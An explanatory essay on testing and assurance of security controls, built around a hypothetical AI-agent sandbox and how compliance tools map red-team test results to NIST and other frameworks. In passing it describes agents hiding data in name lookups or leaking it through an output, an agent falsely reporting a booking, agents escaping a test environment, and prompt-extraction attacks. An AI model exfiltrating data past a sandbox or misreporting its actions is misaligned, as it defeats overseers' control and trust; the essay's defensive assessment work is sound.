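# When a passing test is evidence that a safety control holds

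## Controls, test cases, tags and the argument that joins them

Organisations that build or run computer systems often have to show that certain safeguards are in place. The safeguards usually come from a framework, a catalogue of requirements published by a standards body, a regulator or a large customer. One common way to show that the safeguards work is to test them. Engineers label each test with the safeguards it should bear on, run the tests, and report a safeguard as in place once the tests with its label have passed. They are inferring a lasting fact about the system (the safeguard works) from an event (a test passed), and that inference can be wrong even when everybody ran the test exactly as written.

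### The terms

A *control* is a safeguard or practice that a framework requires. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *security control* in its glossary as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Its definition of *security control and privacy control* is wider and includes any means of managing risk, such as policies, procedures and organisational structures. Both a firewall and a yearly risk review are controls in this wider sense. Engineers sometimes also use the word for a single automated check, which confuses the requirement with the means of checking it.

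The check is a *test case*, a defined way of trying out a system, with a rule for deciding whether the outcome is a pass or a fail. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a NIST manual for assessors, describes testing as exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. A *pass* means that the two matched under those conditions.

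Describing tests of AI agents requires three more terms, which come from *Demystifying evals for AI agents* by the AI developer Anthropic. An AI agent is a program in which a language model calls tools and acts over many steps. A *trial* is one attempt at a test case, and there are usually several because a model's output varies from run to run. A *grader* is the logic that scores the attempt. The *outcome* is the state of the environment at the end, which may differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

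A *claim* is a statement about a system that is either true or false, such as "no program in this environment can reach the internet". *Evidence* is what somebody observed. *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) treats the step from evidence to claim as a bridge between observations and the concepts people use to describe the system. A log of ten refused connections is evidence, but the claim also covers connections that aren't in the log, such as one that an agent tries next month by a different route.

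A *tag* is a label on a test case or its result that names the control someone judges the test to bear on. In a careful version of this idea, Ross and Pillitteri break each requirement into short "determination statements" for the assessor to settle, and number each statement after its requirement so that a reader can trace a finding back. Traceability lets an outsider find the tests behind an entry in a compliance table, but it doesn't establish whether those tests support the entry. The drafters' note to the U.S. Code's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence* (2011) explains that relevance is a relation between an item of evidence and the matter to be proved, not an inherent characteristic of the item. Likewise, ten refused connections can bear on one control and not on another, whichever tags an engineer attaches to them.

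Many people act on tagged results. Ross and Pillitteri's intended readers include system developers, auditors, contracting officers and the officials who authorise a system to run. A developer uses the result to decide whether to release a product, and an auditor uses it to decide whether to sign. A regulator, or a government department that wrote the requirement into a contract, wants to know whether the supplier complied. A buyer may be comparing two suppliers. Only the developer is sure to be able to read the test's code. Someone who sees only a table with a tick beside a control's number has to take the connection between the two on trust.

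NIST stated in its announcement of a draft of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) that control assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork". Assessors should find out how far the controls are correctly implemented, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. A single pass might be evidence for only one of these.

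### The sandbox and its ten connection attempts

Suppose a company has an AI agent that writes code and runs it in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment that isolates faulty or hostile programs from everything outside it. The company prohibits all outbound network connections from the sandbox.

To test the rule, an engineer writes a script that runs inside the sandbox and tries ten times to connect to a web server outside. Each attempt is one trial. The grader is a few lines of code that count the errors, and the test passes if all ten attempts fail. As is common in security testing, the test passes when something does not happen. This is awkward because many things besides a working sandbox can stop a connection.

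The engineer then tags the test with 03.13.06, "Network Communications – Deny by Default – Allow by Exception", a real requirement from the NIST catalogue for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. Ross and Pillitteri divide it into two determination statements, one for denying network traffic by default and one for allowing it by exception. The company's rule is stricter because it permits no exceptions. Besides testing, Ross and Pillitteri let the assessor examine configuration settings, design documents and audit records, or interview the administrators.

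03.13.06 is a general security control that wasn't written for AI agents. NIST is working on overlays, which adapt its general controls to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed subjects. (The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed it to follow an executive order on federal terminology.) Until those overlays exist, a team that wants a NIST tag for its agent sandbox has to use a general security control and decide for itself what the control means there.

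The script runs, ten errors come back, and the company's dashboard shows 03.13.06 as satisfied.

### The five premises

The argument starts from the observation that the tagged test passed, and it needs five more premises to conclude that the control holds.

1. The test bears on what the control demands.
2. The tests reach every part of that demand.
3. A control that did not hold would probably have made the test fail.
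4. There were enough independent trials.
5. The score reflects the property the control names, and the result carries over to real use.

Any of them can be false while the sandbox test goes on passing.

Suppose a colleague adds a second tag, for requirement 03.13.04, which concerns unauthorised transfer of information through shared system resources. Preventing such transfer is also a kind of isolation, but refused network connections have no bearing on what one program can read from memory that another has used. Premise 1 is therefore false for the new tag.

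Premise 2 is false if the sandbox has a route out that the script never tries. All ten attempts go to a web server, but the sandbox may still forward name lookups (queries that turn a web address into a numerical one) to an outside machine. An agent can hide data in those queries.

Premise 3 is false if somebody has switched off the outside web server. Ten attempts would then fail even from a sandbox with no firewall.

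A fault that lets one connection in twenty through at random illustrates premise 4. The control would still block all of ten independent attempts about 60 per cent of the time, and ten attempts made in the same second may not be independent.

Premise 5 has two halves, and either can be false. If a firewall discards incoming replies but lets outgoing packets through, the test produces ten timeouts, and the grader counts them as ten blocked connections although every packet left the sandbox. Or the score may be accurate for the freshly built sandbox that the team tested but not for the working copy, where the team later opens a route so that agents can download software.

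These premises overlap. If a test has no bearing on a control, a breach of the control is unlikely to make it fail, so when premise 1 is false, premise 3 usually is too. The premises are still worth separating because their failures need different repairs. The engineer has to delete a wrong tag in one case and write a new test for name lookups in another. If the server is dead, the test needs a check that the server answers when the sandbox is deliberately open. If the fault is rare, the test needs more attempts on different days, and if the working copy has changed, that copy needs to be tested. A team that knows only that its evidence is "weak" will be tempted to run the same test again because that is the easiest repair.

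Financial auditors have a rule against this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit standards in the United States, separates the *sufficiency* of evidence, meaning its quantity, from its *appropriateness*, meaning its relevance and reliability. Under *AS 1105*, auditors cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type. Similarly, if a server is switched off, ten thousand attempts to reach it are no better evidence that a control works than ten. More tests can therefore help only with premise 4, the only premise that concerns quantity.

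The audit standard also contains versions of two other premises. It makes relevance depend partly on whether a procedure tests the control directly, which is close to premise 1. It also cautions that watching people at work provides evidence only about the moment of observation, and that being observed may change how they perform the process. That is the second half of premise 5, which auditors had to consider long before anyone tested an AI agent.

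### Some evidence and enough evidence

A pass can count in favour of a control and still be too little to act on. Courts treat relevance and sufficiency as separate questions. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact of consequence more or less probable. The drafters defended this low bar by quoting an older textbook, "A brick is not a wall". Whether all the evidence together proves the case is a question of sufficiency, which the rule does not settle. If the outside server was running, the ten refused connections make it more probable that the sandbox is closed. A dashboard that converts them directly into "satisfied" skips the question of whether they are sufficient.

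How much a pass adds depends on how much more likely a pass is when the control holds than when it does not. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. Rushby illustrates it with invented numbers. A correct system almost always passes the test, and an incorrect one passes 33 per cent of the time. The example's assumptions put the probability that the system is correct at about 98.5 per cent before the test, and a pass raises it to 99.5 per cent. The pass is some evidence, but the test is a poor barrier against faulty systems, since one in three would get through.

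How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument for this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He observed that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so whoever accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. One of his examples was the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, which people rightly want to be very sure of before they accept it.

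How much evidence the sandbox needs also depends on the risk. An engineer checking whether last night's change broke the firewall may be content with ten refused connections, because a wrong answer wastes a little time and later checks will probably expose it. A laboratory that plans to put an agent in the same sandbox and instruct it to attack computer systems needs far more evidence than those ten refused connections. Under PCAOB's standard, the greater the risk associated with a control, the more evidence the auditor should obtain.

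NIST lets organisations decide how much assessment to do. Its *Assessment Cases Overview*, which introduces worked examples for assessors, gives each action a basic, a focused and a comprehensive form. The basic form uses a representative sample and a high-level test, and the comprehensive form uses a larger sample and more thorough testing. Organisations choose among the forms according to the confidence they want. Ross and Pillitteri likewise set no number of methods or objects that an assessor must use. This flexibility is sensible because systems differ so much, but it means that somebody has to decide what is enough in each case, and a tag does not record that decision.

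An assessor can reach one of two findings. "Satisfied" means a fully acceptable result. "Other than satisfied" means that the control may have faults or that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. Doubt therefore rightly counts against a finding of "satisfied". A dashboard that turns green at the first pass reverses this, and gives a control with one weak test the same mark as a control that a team has examined for months.

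An organisation that has to defend its judgement to outsiders can present it as an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. One of NIST's definitions of the term also includes the argument's explicit assumptions. An assurance case for safety is called a *safety case*.

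## What measurement requirements and isolation requirements demand

Checking premise 1, that a test bears on what a control demands, requires reading the control. Some controls require an organisation to carry out an evaluation and record its findings, while others require the system itself to have a property, such as being safe or keeping its programs apart. A passing test means something different for each kind, and a team that relies on the control's name will easily confuse them. Isolation rules need separate treatment because they forbid something in every run of a system. For one important form of isolation, even a complete record of a single run would not reveal a breach.

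### Requirements to evaluate and requirements to show a result

The AI Risk Management Framework is NIST's voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or use AI systems. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. GOVERN sets up policies and responsibilities, MAP identifies the risks of a system in its context, MEASURE analyses and tracks those risks, and MANAGE covers how to respond to them. MEASURE has 22 numbered subcategories, most of them a sentence or two long. Some testing tools already label their test cases with these numbers, but NIST is revising the framework, so the numbers and wording may change.

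Four of the subcategories show how far the demands differ.

| Subcategory | What the organisation has to do | What has to be true of the system |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.5 | Demonstrate validity and reliability; document how far they generalise beyond the conditions of development | It is valid and reliable |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Evaluate safety risks regularly; demonstrate safety | It is safe, its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and it can fail safely |
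| MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluate and document security and resilience | Nothing stated |
| MEASURE 2.13 | Evaluate and document how well the testing metrics and processes work | Nothing stated |

Suppose the company with the sandbox listed "agent reaches the internet" as a security risk when it worked through MAP. The engineer runs the script, and three of the ten connections succeed. The engineer then writes a report that gives the date, the configuration, the script and the three successful connections. The company has now met 2.7 for this risk, even though the sandbox failed the test, because it has evaluated the system's security and documented the result.

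A pass would not have been enough to satisfy MEASURE 2.7 either. If all ten connections had failed but the only record was a green square on a dashboard, the company would have done the evaluation without documenting it. MEASURE 2.7 also covers security and resilience "as identified in the map function". The company's list may include theft of the model or recovery after an attack, and refused connections are not evidence about either. The best evidence for 2.7 is a set of evaluation reports next to the list of risks, so that a reader can check that the company evaluated each risk, whether or not the tests passed.

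Under this reading, a company could find the same flaw every month, report it every month and still comply with 2.7. Deciding what to do about the flaw belongs to MANAGE, another part of the framework. There, NIST expects organisations to use measurement results to decide whether development or deployment should proceed, and to plan a response to each high-priority risk. Separating evaluation from that decision is useful because a team that could satisfy an evaluation requirement only by getting good results would have a motive to write easy tests. NIST's *Measure*, a companion page of suggested actions, recommends that organisations examine what incentives their testing processes create for identifying risks, and whether the testers are independent enough to do the job.

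The quality of the test still matters to 2.7, because a script that could not have found a hole hardly evaluates anything. MEASURE 2.13 separately requires an evaluation of the tests themselves. Suppose the engineer opens the firewall on purpose, runs the script and still gets ten errors, because the script contains a misspelt address. A written account of this is good evidence for 2.13, even though it shows that the test was worthless. The original ten refused connections are not evidence for 2.13, because they don't show whether the script can detect an open route.

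Like 2.7, several other subcategories require an organisation to examine and document privacy risk, fairness or environmental impact, but don't specify what the result must be. MEASURE 1.1 requires organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, so a company can comply with it, for a given risk, without running any test. The companion page suggests recording why the team left a risk unmeasured and which metrics it considered and rejected.

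Whether a company meets 2.5 and 2.6 depends on the result. To demonstrate that a system is safe, a company needs a safe system and evidence that it is safe, so a safe system that nobody has examined still fails the requirement. A pass can contribute to that evidence, but a single test rarely covers all the conditions. For instance, the ten refused connections provide no information about whether the agent fails safely when given a task beyond its knowledge.

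MEASURE 2.6 also requires the remaining risk to be within the organisation's tolerance, which the organisation must determine and document under MAP 1.5. Testing can't set that tolerance, and until the organisation sets it, nobody can judge whether a given failure rate is acceptable. Once it is set, a control can fail a test and still leave the risk within tolerance. For example, if one connection in ten thousand gets out of a sandbox that contains only public data, the organisation has broken its own rule against outbound connections but may still be within its tolerance for safety risk.

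MEASURE 2.5 requires that the system be valid and reliable, and that the organisation document how far that conclusion extends beyond the conditions of development. MEASURE 2.3 requires a demonstration under conditions similar to those of deployment. A pass on a freshly built sandbox, reported without a description of the sandbox in daily use, does not fully meet either requirement. The companion page explains this caution by describing current AI systems as brittle and prone to transfer badly outside their training environment. It also recommends looking beyond average performance for clusters of failures that could have serious consequences.

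### How an assessor reaches a finding

NIST's general manual for assessing controls, SP 800-53A, breaks each control into determination statements like those for 03.13.06, which helps separate requirements for a record from requirements for a working safeguard. NIST (2022) published the current fifth revision in January 2022 and added assessment procedures for three new controls and enhancements in August 2025. According to *800-53a*, an unofficial online digest of the revised text, the assessor reaches a separate finding on each statement.

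Ross and Pillitteri derived their procedures from the same manual. Their entry for privileged accounts, which have special powers over a system, divides the requirement into three statements. The assessor determines whether the organisation has defined who may have such an account, whether the system restricts the accounts to those people, and whether the organisation requires those people to use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. A document can settle the first point, while a test of the account system is useful for the second. The third concerns a rule for staff, which may or may not be enforced by a technical mechanism. A single pass with the tag 03.01.06 would not show which of the three somebody had checked.

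Requirements with the same number can differ between documents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information* (2026) adapts Ross and Pillitteri's manual and keeps the number 03.01.06 for privileged accounts, but it also requires administrators to do their privileged work from a dedicated physical workstation, isolated from all other functions and networks. Tests that cover the whole American requirement therefore cover only part of the Canadian one.

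An assessor may check each statement by examination, interview or test. Examination includes reading documents, looking at a mechanism and watching an activity. An assessor can read a security policy or discuss it with its writer but cannot run it, so a requirement for a policy, a definition or a decision calls for examination or interviews, however good the company's automated tests are.

Each method has two attributes, *depth* and *coverage*. Depth is the rigour and level of detail of the work. Coverage, in this manual, is its breadth, meaning the number and types of things the assessor examines, tests or asks about. (The Canadian version calls this "scope", which avoids confusion with coverage in the sense of the share of a list that tests reach.) NIST's worked examples use a different verb for each level of depth. An assessor who *observes* a mechanism watches whether it appears to operate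 as intended and looks for obvious errors. One who *inspects* it investigates actively, and one who *analyses* it adds a thorough and detailed study.

The sandbox script is shallow and narrow by these standards. It is shallow because its author needed no knowledge of how the firewall works, whereas *800-53a* describes comprehensive testing as drawing on detailed designs and source code. It is narrow because it ran in only one sandbox. The company could increase coverage by running the script in every sandbox it operates, and depth by studying the firewall's code and aiming new attempts at likely weak points. Doing only one of these would leave a gap. For example, if the script misses a flaw in one sandbox, it will miss the same flaw in every identical sandbox.

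A finding of "satisfied" applies only to the part of the control covered by its determination statement. The single tick for 03.13.06 on the company's dashboard therefore combines two findings. According to the digest, the quality of an assessment depends on how sound the reasons are for choosing its methods and objects. An assessor may rely on testing alone, but has to explain why testing was enough for that determination statement.

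### What a test of process isolation leaves open

Such an explanation would be hard to give for process isolation. myctrl.tools' *SC-39 Process Isolation*, an online copy of the entry in NIST's control catalogue, reads "Maintain a separate execution domain for each executing system process." A process is a running program. It usually gets a separate domain by having its own address space, a set of memory locations that other processes cannot use. Processes then cannot alter each other's running code, and they communicate only in ways that the system's security functions control.

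An SC-39 tag on the connection test would be as wrong as the one for 03.13.04, though an engineer might well add it because the catalogue names sandboxing as one technology for process isolation. A sandbox that keeps every process in its own memory complies with SC-39 but can still have internet access, in which case the ten connection attempts would succeed. A computer with its network cable unplugged can run all its programs in one shared region of memory. The ten attempts would fail there, even though the computer violates SC-39.

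A more suitable test has one process try to read and overwrite another's memory. The assessor has to determine whether the system maintains a separate domain for each executing process, and this test would only partly establish that, even if the operating system refused every attempt.

The word "each" covers every process, including those that start only during an update or after a crash, but the test involved only two. "Maintain" covers the whole period of operation, but the test lasted a few seconds. "Separate" describes how the system arranges its memory, which the tester did not see. The processes could have been refused access because they have separate address spaces, or because they share one in which the locations the script tried happened to be protected. The tester also can't tell from the refusals which channels between processes should exist. Many systems let chosen processes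 share some memory for speed, and an assessor who finds such a region needs to know whether anybody approved it.

Examination and interviews can fill some of these gaps. Design documents describe how the operating system allots memory to all processes, including those the test never started. The settings show whether an administrator has switched any protection off. A developer may mention in an interview that two services share memory, which nobody had written down. These sources are fallible too, since documents go out of date and developers forget. A test is good at catching such errors because it exercises the real machine. For example, it can reveal that one process overwrites another's memory even though the documents describe separate address spaces.

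Much of the evidence may come from outside the company. According to the catalogue entry, commercial operating systems already offer separate execution domains on suitable processors. Ross and Pillitteri say that independent laboratories often assess such products, and can do so in greater depth because customers install the same product in hundreds of thousands of systems. If the sandbox runs on a cloud provider's machines, the company may also inherit the control from the provider. The company's assessor then has to verify that the system uses the inherited control, but doesn't repeat the provider's assessment. A laboratory's certificate for an operating system is of little help if the company runs the agent with the protection turned off.

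### A rule that one bad run refutes

The company's rule that no outbound connection from the sandbox succeeds can be stated as a claim about sets of runs. A *run* is one complete history of the sandbox, from start-up to shut-down. Let T be the set of all runs the sandbox could produce, and P the set of runs in which no outbound connection succeeds. The rule holds if every run in T is also in P, written T ⊆ P. Computer scientists call a set of runs such as P a *property*.

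A tester observes a few runs in T and checks whether they are in P. One run outside P refutes the rule if the observation is sound, but a faulty grader might count a connection between two programs inside the sandbox as outbound. The breach happens at a definite moment, and nothing later in the run can undo it. Properties that a run can violate only in this way are called *safety properties*, a technical term unrelated to whether anyone gets hurt. Isolation rules of this type do fail in practice. According to a December 2026 Reuters report, OpenAI disclosed that year that AI agents had got out of a test environment.

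Ten runs inside P leave the rest of T unexamined. If T were small, the tester could try all of it, which would amount to a proof. This is sometimes possible for a narrow question. For example, a script can try all 65,535 port numbers, which identify connection points on a networked computer, on one outside server. But the runs in T also differ in their destination, their timing, the form of the message and everything the agent did beforehand. If the agent writes its own programs, the possible variations are practically endless. A sample can still give statistical evidence that breaches are rare, but this is a weaker claim than the rule.

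The company can hire someone to search for a bad run instead of sampling runs blindly. In *penetration testing*, assessors act as a certain class of attacker, with the documents and resources that attacker would have, and try to get round the system's protections. NIST's *800-53a* suggests viewing penetration testing as a way to understand a system, uncover weaknesses and estimate the effort an adversary would need, rather than as a means of verifying security features. Yet it also lists validating existing controls among the things an effective penetration test does. These two statements can both be right if the claim being validated is narrow enough. If skilled attackers work on the sandbox for two weeks and fail, that supports the claim that attackers of that skill will probably need more than two weeks, but it doesn't prove that T ⊆ P.

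### Noninterference and pairs of runs

Information can leave a system without any connection that a tester would recognise as outbound. A stronger requirement is that nothing secret inside the system affects what an outsider sees. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined this as *noninterference* in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

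Their definition treats the system as a machine that starts in a fixed state, carries out commands from its users one after another and shows each user some output. Let w be any sequence of commands. Let purge(w) be the same sequence with every command from the secret group deleted, and let view(w, v) be what an outsider v sees after the machine has carried out w. The secret group does not interfere with the outsiders if, for every sequence w and every outsider v,

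view(w, v) = view(purge(w), v).

The two sides of the equation refer to two different runs, one in which the secret group was active and one in which it did nothing. The outsider must be unable to tell which run took place.

Suppose an employee can place a confidential file in the sandbox before the agent starts, and a customer outside can see only a status line. In one run the employee adds the file and the customer sees "delayed". In a second run the employee adds nothing, everything else stays the same, and the customer sees "on time". The customer can tell from the status line whether the file is there, so the system violates noninterference. Neither run made an outbound connection, and the engineer's script would have passed both times.

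Neither run would look suspicious by itself. A sandbox that always displays "delayed" could have produced the first, one that always displays "on time" could have produced the second, and neither sandbox leaks anything. Any single run is compatible with noninterference, because somebody could build a system that shows outsiders exactly that output whatever the secret users do. A test that judges runs one at a time therefore cannot refute noninterference.

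Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider developed a general theory of such cases in *Hyperproperties* (2010). A property classifies individual runs as good or bad, while a *hyperproperty*, which they defined as a set of sets of runs, classifies whole systems. A system has a hyperproperty if the set of all its possible runs is a member of that hyperproperty. Every property has an equivalent hyperproperty. For the ban on connections, it is the set of all sets of runs in which no run makes a successful connection. Noninterference has no equivalent property, because whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system can produce.

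A requirement is called *k-safety* if some group of at most k runs is always enough to expose a violation. Refuting the ban on connections takes one bad run. Refuting noninterference takes two in a deterministic system, where the same commands always lead to the same output. A tester can therefore run two copies of the sandbox side by side, with the same public inputs and different secrets, and fail the test if an outsider could see any difference. The two copies form one larger system, for which noninterference is an ordinary property that one double run can refute. Passing many double runs still proves nothing about the pairs that nobody tried.

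AI agents complicate this design because a language model's output varies from run to run. If the status line differs between the two copies, the difference may come from the confidential file or from chance. Where the software permits it, a tester can make both copies use the same random choices. The tester can instead compare how often each status appears over many runs with and without the file. Some definitions of noninterference for probabilistic systems require only that whatever an outsider sees could also have occurred with different secrets. No finite number of runs can refute that, because a matching run may be possible even if it has not yet occurred.

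Claims about averages have a similar structure. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on a system's mean response time over all its runs, which one slow run does not break. A company that claims reliability under MEASURE 2.5 may mean that its system answers correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. This claim also describes the whole set of runs, so one wrong answer does not refute it. A test that fails at the first wrong answer is too strict for this claim, although the same rule would be right for the ban on outbound connections.

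Strict noninterference is more than most organisations want. A log-in page reveals a little about a password whenever it rejects a guess, and an agent that summarises a confidential file for a customer has to let the file affect what the customer sees. Someone therefore has to decide which flows of information to permit before a difference between two runs can count as a breach. Requirement 03.13.04, on shared system resources, also depends on such a decision. Ross and Pillitteri split it into preventing "unauthorized" and "unintended" transfers, and an assessor can't learn from test output what people authorised or intended.

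### Other grounds for believing in isolation

A tester sees runs one or two at a time, but someone who studies what produces them (the design, the code or the settings) can sometimes reach a conclusion about all of them.

Design analysis starts with a list of the ways out. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security illustrates incomplete protection with a fence around only three-quarters of a perimeter. A tester who pushes on that fence in ten places will find it solid and can miss the gap that a map would show. For the sandbox, an analyst would list every device, shared folder and service through which data could leave. If the design contains no network device and only one shared folder, the analyst can rule out whole types of connection and concentrate on who reads that folder. The conclusion applies to the real sandbox only if the engineers built it as designed.

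A proof can cover every run of a mathematical model, including all the command sequences in the definition of noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer showed in *Unwinding and Inference Control* (1984) how to reduce such a proof to conditions on single commands. Roughly, no secret command may change the part of the system's state that outsiders can see, and two states that look the same to an outsider must still look the same after the same command. If every command meets these conditions, noninterference holds by induction for sequences of any length.

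Such proofs exist for real software. In *seL4* (2013), Toby Murray and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof of a form of noninterference for the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core that controls memory and access to hardware). The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as specified, and it does not cover information that leaks through timing. A company that runs an agent on seL4 can rely on the proof only if its own machines meet the proof's assumptions, which it has to check separately.

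Configuration review takes less work, and most teams can do it. If a firewall's last rule rejects all traffic that no earlier rule has allowed, an assessor who reads the full list can tell how the rules treat even destinations that no tester would have thought to try. The assessor can misread the list or miss a second route that bypasses the firewall. The firewall may also fail to follow its settings. A few connection attempts help check that it does follow them, and the settings cover the destinations that those attempts leave out.

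The Canadian manual makes this distinction with the terms *strength* and *assurance*. The strength of a control is its potential to protect, and a stronger control takes an attacker more effort to defeat. Assurance is confidence that the control is designed and built correctly and operates as intended. The manual's example is a log-in system that requires more than one proof of identity, which is strong in concept but offers little assurance if nobody has reviewed or tested it. A sandbox with no network device is also a strong design. Ten refused connections can add some assurance that the company is using that design, but they could not make a weak design strong.

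Monitoring adds evidence from real use. MEASURE 2.4 requires organisations to monitor the behaviour of an AI system in production, and Ross and Pillitteri's requirement 03.14.06 includes monitoring outbound traffic for unusual or unauthorised activity. A monitor records runs that no tester would have thought of, and it keeps recording after the team changes the sandbox. But an alarm often comes only after the data has left, unless the monitor can also cut the connection. A log with no alarms has the same weakness as a passed test, because a broken monitor would produce the same log. A monitor that checks each run separately also cannot detect interference. In the status line example, it would record "delayed" on one day and "on time" on another, and find nothing wrong on either day.

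## Tags that link tests to controls, and how they multiply

Comparing a test with the exact wording of a control takes time, and a company with thousands of test results can't do it for each one, so software assigns many of the tags. On a dashboard, a tag that a program copied from a table looks the same as one that an expert thought about for an hour. Anyone relying on a tag therefore needs to know where it came from.

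### Where tags come from

An engineer can set a tag by hand, as in the sandbox example. A testing tool may have a built-in table that gives each type of test its tags. A *crosswalk*, a table that maps the controls of one framework to those of another, can turn one tag into several. An administrator can choose default controls for results that arrive without a tag. A language model can also read a result and suggest a control.

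DefectDojo, a program that gathers results from many security scanners, uses all of these sources and ranks them for cases where they disagree. According to DefectDojo's *Control Coverage (Pro)*, a person's choice comes first, followed by a crosswalk from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which applies to the agency's own configuration checklists. Control numbers in a scanner's output come third, because the program has to pick them out of free text. The administrator's defaults come fourth, and unconfirmed suggestions from a language model come last.

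This order ranks the sources by authority, not by how strongly a result bears on a control. A tag someone set hastily by hand still outranks DISA's crosswalk. An administrator chooses the defaults before a particular result exists, so a default tag doesn't mean anyone considered that result.

The tags in DefectDojo mostly belong to weaknesses that a scanner has found. Somebody who follows a wrong tag on a weakness will look at the wrong control and probably notice the mistake. A wrong tag is more dangerous on a passing test, because nobody has a reason to investigate it.

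Dreadnode makes software for *red teaming*, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Each type of attack in the software has a fixed set of tags, and the software applies them to every finding from that attack. One example in Dreadnode's *Compliance* is an attack that tries to make a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. Its findings get four tags:

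- system prompt leakage, from a list of ten risks by OWASP, a software security organisation
- direct prompt injection, from MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques
- input manipulation, from Google's security framework
- MEASURE, from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

The OWASP, MITRE and Google tags describe the attack, so they are accurate whether or not it succeeds. The NIST tag names a whole function, so a reader can't tell which of its subcategories the finding is meant to apply to. Dreadnode recommends using the tagged results to decide whether a model is ready for release, and exporting them for regulators as evidence of adversarial testing. The results are good evidence that the company tried certain attacks, but a regulator who wants to know whether the company has met a particular subcategory would have to look at the attacks themselves.

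### One test under thirteen requirements

Promptfoo is a red-teaming tool for applications built on language models, and each of its plugins generates test cases on one theme. The "excessive-agency" plugin tests whether a system oversteps its role. According to Promptfoo's *Excessive Agency Plugin*, the grader considers whether the system claims to perform impossible actions, asks for clarification when appropriate, and uses only tools that are allowed and necessary. In one example, five test cases check whether an appointment assistant falsely claims to book appointments directly or open external calendars.

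A table of settings in Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* assigns this plugin to 13 of the 22 MEASURE subcategories: 1.1, 1.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.9, 2.13, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3. It is the only plugin assigned to 2.3, 2.5, 2.9 and 2.13. Altogether, 19 plugins account for 49 links to subcategories.

If the appointment assistant passes all five test cases, that is some evidence for MEASURE 2.5, on validity and reliability, because an assistant that claims to have made bookings it can't make is unreliable. The pass may also support 2.3, on performance in conditions like those of deployment, if the test requests resemble real ones. It might contribute a little to validating the model under 2.9. The other ten subcategories concern what the company does, such as choosing metrics or consulting experts. If running the test counts towards any of these, it counts equally whether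 the assistant passes or fails, as with MEASURE 2.7.

This growth could be called *tag inflation*. A test is said to support more and more controls while what it tests stays the same. The five cases test the same behaviour of the same assistant whether they have one tag or thirteen.

Promptfoo says its full set of plugins tests a system against all of NIST's measurement criteria, but its list omits MEASURE 1.3, on involving independent assessors, and has no plugin for 2.12, on environmental impact. Its section on limitations explains that 2.12 requires infrastructure monitoring, 3.3 requires organisational feedback procedures, and 4.3 requires business context beyond automated testing. It also recommends combining automated red teaming with governance, documentation and stakeholder involvement. These warnings are sensible, but 3.3 and 4.3 have the excessive-agency tag anyway, and someone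 who sees only the results may never read the warnings.

Tags do more damage when a program uses them to decide whether a control passes. DTX's *AI Compliance & Risk Frameworks*, the documentation of another testing tool, describes marking each control PASS or FAIL based on the results of the plugins linked to it. The tool reuses these plugins across controls and frameworks. The sample report gives MEASURE 1.1 a PASS and MEASURE 2.1 a FAIL. NIST's MEASURE 2.1 requires an organisation to document its test sets, metrics and tools. The tool could therefore fail a company with excellent documentation because its model did badly on the tests, or pass a company with no documentation.

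Promptfoo's table may soon reach more people. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy the company, subject to closing conditions. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, and include reports that help customers meet governance and compliance expectations. By OpenAI's account, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already used Promptfoo's tools. OpenAI also scheduled its own hosted testing service, Evals, to shut down on 30 November (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*), so Evals users need somewhere else to run their tests.

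### Summaries that change the demand

A tool's summary of a requirement can differ from the official text. An engineer may then choose a test that fits the summary, while an auditor who sees the requirement's number looks up the official text. Six subcategories in Promptfoo's list show how large the difference can be.

| Subcategory | Promptfoo's summary | NIST's demand |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.4 | Evaluate safety risks regularly | Monitor the system's functions and behaviour in production |
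| MEASURE 2.6 | Evaluate the potential for misuse and abuse | Evaluate safety risks regularly and demonstrate that the system is safe |
| MEASURE 2.8 | Evaluate privacy and data protection practices | Examine risks associated with transparency and accountability |
| MEASURE 2.9 | Assess and document risk values | Explain, validate and document the model, and interpret its output in context |
| MEASURE 2.13 | Assess how well transparency methods work | Evaluate how well the testing metrics and processes work |
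| MEASURE 4.1 | Set up ways for users and stakeholders to report problems | Connect methods of measuring risk to the deployment context, in consultation with experts and users |

For 2.8, Promptfoo uses three plugins that test access control (whether users can reach data or functions that should be off limits to them). These plugins are reasonable tests of data protection, but if the company reports passing results under 2.8, an auditor reading NIST's text will conclude that the company has examined its transparency and accountability risks.

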